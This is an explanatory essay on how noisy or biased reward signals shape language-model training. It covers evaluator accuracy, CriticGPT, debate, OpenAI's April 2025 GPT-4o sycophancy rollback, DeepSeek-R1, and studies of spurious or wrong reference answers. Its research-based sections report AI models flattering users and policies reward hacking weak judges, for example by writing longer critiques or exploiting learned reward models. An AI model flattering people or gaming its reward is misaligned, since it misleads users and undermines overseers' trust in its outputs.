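For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Model is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
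|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 720 | 20 | 3% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The evaluator is equally good in every row. Hardly any rewards go to wrong answers on the easy task, but most do on a task where the model succeeds one time in twenty.

Training can still work in the lower rows if the errors are random. *Rate or Fate* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the model keeps moving towards right answers as long as the evaluator accepts them at a higher rate than wrong ones. For example, if the model is right 5% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 14% of all answers. The acceptance rate for right answers is far above this average, and the rate for wrong ones is slightly below it, so training favours right answers on average,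 even though they earn a minority of the rewards.

This no longer holds if the evaluator's errors have a pattern. Suppose the evaluator still accepts 10% of wrong answers, but these are all of one persuasive type, which it always accepts. If the policy is right 5% of the time, 1,000 answers include 95 persuasive wrong ones and 50 right ones. The evaluator rewards all of the persuasive wrong answers but only 90% of the right ones, so training favours the persuasive type, which was already almost twice as common. If the policy were right 80% of the time, 1,000 answers would include 20 persuasive wrong ones and 800 right ones, and the policy would take far longer to drift towards the persuasive type, if it did at all.

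In practice, the evaluator usually becomes less accurate too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The majority verdict was correct for 80.6% of all the sentences, but for only 71.3% of the 280 where an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. If the evaluator in the table accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when 5% of answers were right, 88% of the accepted answers would be wrong, up from 68%.

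### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

AI might help evaluators who struggle because the work is hard. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on specific passages of another model's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it.

A critic trained on people's preferences, like any other policy trained this way, might learn to write critiques that merely sound perceptive if people reward them. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which had found the bug because they knew where it was. OpenAI used the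 rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code without help, taking about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular software library. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), instead gives that figure for a comparison between CriticGPT's critiques and ChatGPT's.

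The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed its critique to another contractor, who substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's effect, because the 24% comes only from answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a mistaken critique.

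CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of them and sometimes added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but they were no more thorough than CriticGPT's. Contractors preferred these assisted critiques to unassisted ones about 60% of the time.

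McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted judgements, so the experiment does not show whether better reviews lead to a better policy. They note that better reviews might not improve the policy, because a critic can correct some human biases but introduce its own, which everyone who uses it may then share. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about a problem that did not exist.

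### Showing the evidence or giving a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied which kinds of help mislead people. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Overall, it was right 87.7% of the time, more often than people were. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers focused on those sentences and compared unaided raters with nine groups that each saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

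Unaided raters averaged 69.3%. Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, raised the average to 73.3% and was the only kind of help that produced a statistically significant improvement. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence had not misled them.

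Adding the reasoning and the verdict increased both the benefit and the harm of the help. Raters scored 84% to 86% when the fact-checker was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to give useful help to people who can see the output of an AI system that is usually right.

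A quotation gives the rater something to check, and it can be informative even if the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from it. A reported bug is similar if the reviewer can run the code and watch it fail. A rater who could not check the original sentence will often be unable to check a verdict given without evidence, and so must decide how far to trust the fact-checker instead of how far to trust the answer.

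One remedy is for evaluators to work out their own answer before seeing the proposed one. In Zhou's experiment, the model judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when instructed to recompute the solution. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted about 1%. But the judge could solve about 93% of those problems by itself, and the method offers much less protection on problems the judge cannot solve.

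Jain and colleagues got the best results by using the fact-checker's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high and giving the rest to people who could see its evidence. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. In a later round, when the raters had more practice and were more accurate without help, seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence levels, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences.

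### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, including some the judge would have missed. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in a series of experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and roughly half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments.

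Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, a single adviser argued for either a right or a wrong answer, regardless of the adviser's own view, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The adviser is similar to an ordinary policy in RLHF, which presents one answer and is rewarded if the evaluator accepts it. The benefit of debate may be smaller than it looks, because the debate group started below 50% and even changing answers at random would have brought some improvement. The final 57.6% is also not far above guessing. Combining several participants' votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

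An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a gain of 6.9% from debate on claims about COVID-19, and a loss of 1.3% with a single adviser. But Jain and colleagues, who tried nine kinds of help, found that debate did not improve on unaided work. Their raters could search the web themselves and saw only one statement from each side. Debate may therefore be most useful to people who hold a false belief and have no other way to check it.

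Model judges benefit less reliably from debate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. But debate can make a weak judge harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. When the policy also learned to criticise its own solutions, and was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject them, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed high. Training with reference answers reached 77.3%.

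In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error.

They could detect the problem because they had reference answers to compare with the judge's decisions. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues knew where the inserted bugs were, and Jain and colleagues had carefully established labels for their sentences. On questions with no known answers, a developer needs expert audits to tell when the helper is wrong. Likewise, mathematicians must establish whether the verdicts of models trained to verify mathematical proofs are correct.

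## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings against expert testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts justify. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had accepted wrong answers because they had too little time to check them. More time would not have helped ChatGPT's users, who knew whether they liked an answer but not how its advice would turn out.

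### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

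OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that the new reward and these other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

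Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report a diagnosis from inside the company that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

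OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one of several candidates, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The test was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now also part of the reward.

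The third source of evidence was the "vibe check", OpenAI's name for having experienced employees spend time talking to each new model. Some of these employees said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because developers can test for a specific fault but find it hard to act on vague unease.

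OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert argues that engineers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings, and that a long list of good scores makes it easy to forget what they don't measure. A few uneasy testers must have looked like weak evidence beside so many favourable numbers, even though none of those numbers measured the fault.

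Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April. Lambert regards the episode as an error and says that the people who train models' behaviour are not thinking about retention. Both accounts could be right, since the people who choose between candidate models may aim at retention even if the people who train them do not.

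OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call". Willison, a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when testers' impressions are the only evidence and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

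### How a modest second reward can favour flattery

People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, so the rating mostly reflects how the answer feels. Suppose someone describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was right. A reply that takes their side is pleasant to read. If it leads them to lose the friendship, they will find out weeks later, and hardly anyone goes back to change a rating, so the reward never reflects the harm. Collecting more ratings does not help, because they are all biased towards pleasant answers in the same way.

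OpenAI has not published its rewards or their weights, but invented numbers can show how the ranking of two answers may change. Say the main reward gives an honest reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while the reward based on user ratings gives them 0.30 and 0.90. If w is the share of the weight that goes to user ratings, then

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user-rating reward

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
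|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds one seventh, or about 14%. The user ratings have more influence than their weight suggests because they put the two replies 0.60 apart, while the main reward puts them only 0.10 apart. Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. If two signals each favoured flattery by 0.60 and had a weight of 10%, the honest reply would stay ahead when either was added alone but fall behind when both were added. In a group of these two replies, GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1 however close their rewards were, so it would reinforce a narrow lead for flattery as strongly as a wide one.

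Meta deliberately tried something similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. Users did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then compared policies with a heart reward weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so, unlike in the example above, they did not add up different scores for the same answer.

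In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell, more so with the larger weight, and safety scores also fell. The model's tone became bubblier. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and when Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the reward, the policy learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

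Another team at Meta was more cautious about user feedback, although it wanted to make chat characters more engaging. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that signals from users were noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and ended up using predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select answers for fine-tuning.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

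Evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

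Sharma and colleagues also used 266 popular misconceptions to test a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive answers rather than typical ones.

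Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects the person who receives it, which the comparisons above could not show. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns.

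Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering model again. But people who had talked to the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than people who had talked to the critical model.

The comparison probably exaggerates people's taste for flattery. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, with no balanced adviser for comparison. Some participants may have disliked being condemned over a quarrel in which both sides had a point. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after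 the conversation, not what they later did.

Cheng and colleagues also showed that ordinary models flatter users without being told to. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one case from the study, described by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable, while the top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home.

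The best evidence against the idea that people generally prefer flattery comes from a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). It examined three large collections of human comparisons, separated deserved agreement from undeserved, and found that much of the preference for validating answers was for agreeing with users who were right. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from people in five countries.

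The collections diverged when users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters. The gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment, where people leaned towards the less validating answer. In a remark quoted by Lambert, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, as do the people who give ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. The Arena result fits Schulman's idea, though the collections differ in many other ways.

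The problem remains when a model makes the judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

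They also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points.

### What users notice and testers miss

User ratings do reveal faults, and OpenAI still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that people who gave more thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. Users also exposed the flattery in April 2025, within two days of the release, and gave examples. One person had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT had replied that it had potential. A reader can tell what is wrong from a complaint like this, but not from thumbs-up ratings averaged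 over thousands of people.

Expert testers can miss things as well. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called too sycophantic, so the company's review process had already let one flattering model through. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Lambert adds that new models often behave oddly in ways that are hard to pin down, and wonders whether the withdrawn version was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI has not said how often its testers' doubts turned out to be unfounded, so it is hard to know how seriously to take their next warning.

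Longer-term measures would not easily solve the problem. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The effect depends largely on how it measures satisfaction. Counting return visits would have favoured HH, and Cheng's participants were keener to return to the flattering model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and validated people less, some users complained that it was cold. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Asking people weeks later how the advice had worked out would come closer to measuring what matters, but it would be slow, and many users would not know how it had worked out.

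Developers can more easily weigh a tester's impression against user data if they turn it into a test. If a model seems too eager to validate people, they can write prompts in which the user is wrong and count how often the model agrees, much as Sharma and Bhattacharjee did. Someone still has to decide when the user is wrong, and for medical or legal advice that person must be an expert.

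## DeepSeek-R1 and data sets with wrong reference answers

A model can't gain reward through flattery when a program compares its final answer with a stored one. *Tülu 3* (2024) named this kind of training RLVR and described how the Allen Institute for AI added it as a final stage after fine-tuning and training on preferences. Two months later, DeepSeek showed how much a model could learn from this kind of reward alone. But the reward depends on the stored answers, and researchers later found that many answers in some widely used data sets were wrong.

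### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the experimental one, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. It skipped fine-tuning on example answers because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. Written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer, or whether a program passed its tests, which can also be faulty. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. Neither part assessed the reasoning itself. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in total.

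R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered a step. It was shown no examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, though it had probably seen some before. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

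DeepSeek used a matching rule for these tasks instead of a learned reward model because the rule gives a policy far fewer ways to exploit it. DeepSeek had seen policies exploit learned reward models in long training runs, much as Gao and colleagues' policies exploited their proxies, and repeatedly retraining the reward models to counter this would have taken substantial resources.

### Where DeepSeek went back to examples and preferences

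R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it released, in several stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of curated examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward made answers more readable but slightly less accurate. Next, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The examples combined the model's own best answers with material on other subjects. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

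For these last rewards, DeepSeek did use learned reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in this round, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

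The scores after each stage show what the different kinds of training contributed:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after curated examples | After reasoning rewards | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
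| AlpacaEval 2.0, general helpfulness | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Automatic checks accounted for most of the mathematical ability, and the final R1 never regained R1-Zero's score in science. The preference rewards came with a 25-point rise in general helpfulness. A similar rise on another test, Arena-Hard, is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using that test's prompt format.

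DeepSeek concluded that reasoning ability depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, and that large-scale human annotation is not the key. This summarises its results fairly, but people still had to write the hard questions and work out the answers, and for competition mathematics that takes considerable expertise.

### Does this training add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. On this view, training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and may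 make it lose some of the rarer ones.

What counts as new depends partly on the definition. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% can add at most eight percentage points to that figure, but it makes a correct answer 60 times as likely for someone who asks only once.

A mathematical analysis in *Rate or Fate* supports Yue and colleagues by showing that GRPO cannot learn from a question that the policy never answers correctly. The analysis also predicts that when several approaches lead to a right answer, the one most common at the start crowds out the others, which would explain a loss of variety. But the analysis treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one may help it answer another that it never got right before.

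Zhu and Kang found evidence of such an expansion. Their model trained on correct reference answers had a consistently higher pass@k than the starting model. A model trained on wrong reference answers did better than the starting model with one attempt but up to 6.1% worse with more. The quality of the reference answers may therefore affect whether training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Most of this evidence comes from small models and modest amounts of training, so it is weak evidence of what much longer training on harder problems can add.

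### The case for grounded rewards

The best-known argument for moving away from human judgement is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. They argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They see a similar limit in RLHF. Raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a policy cannot learn a better strategy if raters don't recognise its value.

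They want systems to learn from the consequences of their actions instead, through what they call grounded rewards. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good, rather than guessing from the recipe. The user would still set the goal and could correct the system if it was pursuing the wrong measurements.

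The argument applies well to the GPT-4o update, where people rated advice before they knew how it would turn out. It applies less well to R1-Zero. A program's behaviour when it runs is a real consequence, but a reference answer records a person's earlier judgement. If the answer is right, the policy can find methods that person never thought of, but exploration cannot reveal that a reference answer is wrong.

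### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported results that for a while suggested wrong answers might hardly matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with a series of increasingly poor rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
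|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer marked as wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The researchers traced much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with the random reward or the wrong answers, it wrote code more than 90% of the time. Just making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

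Shao and colleagues think that random rewards strengthened the habit through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% before clipping stops the increase. For a token at 90%, the cap would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops its rise. The effects of random rewards would otherwise cancel out on average, but clipping biases them towards what the model already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards helped in some runs and hurt in others.

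Other researchers dispute this explanation. The test problems may have been in the model's pretraining text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as cited by Gupta and Joshi, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly made problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers, and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and carries no real information about the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model improved with spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle while almost never writing code, so the Python habit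 cannot explain every case.

Low starting scores may also exaggerate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared untrained models' scores in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and listed *Spurious Rewards* among the papers with discrepancies. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before any training.

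The cause is not settled, but the effect has clear limits. Random rewards and wrong answers nearly always failed to improve the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tried. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better. A Qwen model's gain on an older test is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward.

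### How wrong were the wrong answers?

Shao and colleagues made their wrong reference answers by taking the model's most common answer to each question and keeping those that did not match the original reference. In March 2026, Zhu and Kang read 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original reference gave only one. In other cases, the comparison program had failed to recognise the same answer written in a different form.

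To clean the whole set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question. A matching program and then GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. Zhu and Kang checked samples of 100 decisions by hand, adjusted their instructions, and found no errors in the last sample. They removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 questions with answers that really were wrong.

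They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition, than the model trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The average drop grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, with half the answers wrong. None came within three points of ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

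Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. Their model still solved more problems on the first attempt after training on wrong answers than before, so Shao and colleagues were right that a model can improve without correct information. But the new experiments contradict the suggestion that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones. Zhu and Kang did not repeat the test of random rewards, so their experiments do not bear on that result. They instead gave each question a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its reference answer, and the model ended up performing much worse than before training. A likely reason is that a few of its wrong answers matched these numbers by chance. In a group of 16 answers, a single match gets an advantage of about +3.9, the largest possible.

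Mistakes made by people did similar damage. In Zhu and Kang's sample of 600 database questions from the BIRD collection, 372 had needed correction. The researchers trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original sample and on the corrected one. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original sample, measured on a test set of 498 questions, 161 of which other people had already corrected.

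### When noisy rewards still work

*Rate or Fate*, published two months earlier, is more reassuring. A policy can learn even from a very unreliable verifier, provided the verifier rewards right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The analysis calls the difference between the two rates J:

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0.

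J is also the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers. GRPO leaves this gap unchanged when it subtracts the group average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, written σ. If p is the probability that the policy answers wrongly and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the analysis gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything in this formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The formula also shows why hard questions are slow to learn from. With a perfect verifier, a policy that is wrong 99% of the time improves about 130 times more slowly than one that is wrong half the time.

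The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
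| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The change between the last two rows is large, although the verifiers differ only slightly. At the same J of 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. In theory, a positive J below 1 only slows learning, and the policy eventually becomes as good as it would with perfect rewards, but the runs were too short to test this. The theory also assumes that there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy would stop improving at a lower accuracy if J were lower.

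The random rewards that Shao and colleagues used also have a J of 0, so the formula predicts no improvement, yet their model gained 21.4 points. The formula leaves out clipping because clipping has a tiny effect when updates are small, and it also cannot account for memorised test problems.

### Why both findings can hold

*Rate or Fate* corrupted the rewards independently for each answer, so a correct program that was denied its reward once could still receive it the next time. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, causes the same grading error every time the problem is used.

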